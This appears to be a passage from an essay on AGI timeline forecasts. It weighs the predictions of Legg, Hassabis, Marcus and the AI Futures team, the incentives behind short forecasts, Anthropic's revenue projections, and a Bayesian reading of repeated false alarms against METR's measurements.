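Legg's latest figure, 65% by 2028, implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI during 2027. If "by 2028" means before 2028 begins, he is giving the coming year the full 65%. Minimal AGI is a low bar, but Legg wants a demanding test of it. According to The Decoder, teams of people with full access to the system would have to search for months without finding a weak point. A system built in late 2027 might therefore not pass until 2028.

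Hassabis has moved much faster. At Davos in January 2026 he put AGI 5 to 10 years away, and by late May he was saying 2030, plus or minus a year. His October forecast of two to three years moves the middle of his range from mid-2033 to spring 2029, more than four years closer in nine months. (The Free Press Journal notes that outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.)

A change in definition may explain part of that move. In January, Hassabis required a system that could invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and that had the physical skill of elite athletes. Reports of the October forecast mention only the full range of human cognition. His test for the scientific part is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nobody has reported a system that passes.

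Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, sides with the January version and expects no AGI this decade. Other forecasters' uncertainty spans decades. In August, Brendan Halstead, the third member of the AI Futures team, gave a median of January 2029 for an Automated Coder, with a 10% chance before January 2027 and a 10% chance after January 2050. AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a later median, 2047, though they answered before reasoning models existed. None of these dates rules out the November forecasts for 2027.

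### Who gains from a short forecast

The leaders of AI companies have reasons to say that AGI is close, since investors and recruits like to hear it. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, two weeks after METR published its findings. Hassabis has a different motive. Tom's Guide reports that he admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. That may be a good cause, but it means the dates he gives in public serve a purpose besides stating what he believes.

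Sceptics have looked to AI companies' financial plans for signs of what their leaders really expect. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Anthropic expected only $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027, far less than Microsoft's, and argued that such a figure didn't suggest AGI by then. The projection now looks more like caution than a sign that Anthropic doubted AGI was near. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold a year into the $10 billion range. Another year of that growth would take it to about $100 billion, almost three times the projection. As one of Greenblatt's readers suggested, a company looks better if it keeps beating its targets than if it sets an absurdly high one and misses it.

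Company insiders may also have useful information about timelines. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that some AI company researchers they respected expected automated AI research sooner than they did, and maintained this in private as well as in public. The group gave these claims only a little weight because many other researchers had longer timelines. By November, the group thought a SAR was likely in 2027. METR's evidence supports the insiders' view of how fast research was speeding up, but it can't yet show that they were right about when AI research will be automated.

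### What a false alarm tells us

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company leader would announce that AGI is a year away in 90% of the years when it is, and in 45% of the years when it isn't. The announcement is then twice as likely when AGI is a year away. Someone who started from the 8% derived earlier from Nesov's forecast would double the odds from 8:92 to 16:92, which is a probability of about 15%. If the leader makes the same announcement every year, the forecast should stay at 8%.

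A string of false alarms can therefore bring a listener's forecast back to 8%, because it shows that the leader makes such claims too often, but it doesn't push the forecast below 8%. That figure has to come from evidence about AI itself. Much of that evidence has changed since late 2024, and the case now rests largely on METR's measurements.

METR has no history of alarms about AGI, false or correct. Forecasters have lately underestimated quantities they can measure, such as time horizons and research speed, which is a good reason to take METR's figure of 1.9 seriously. But those underestimates don't show how much more of that progress is needed before an AI company can do without its researchers.
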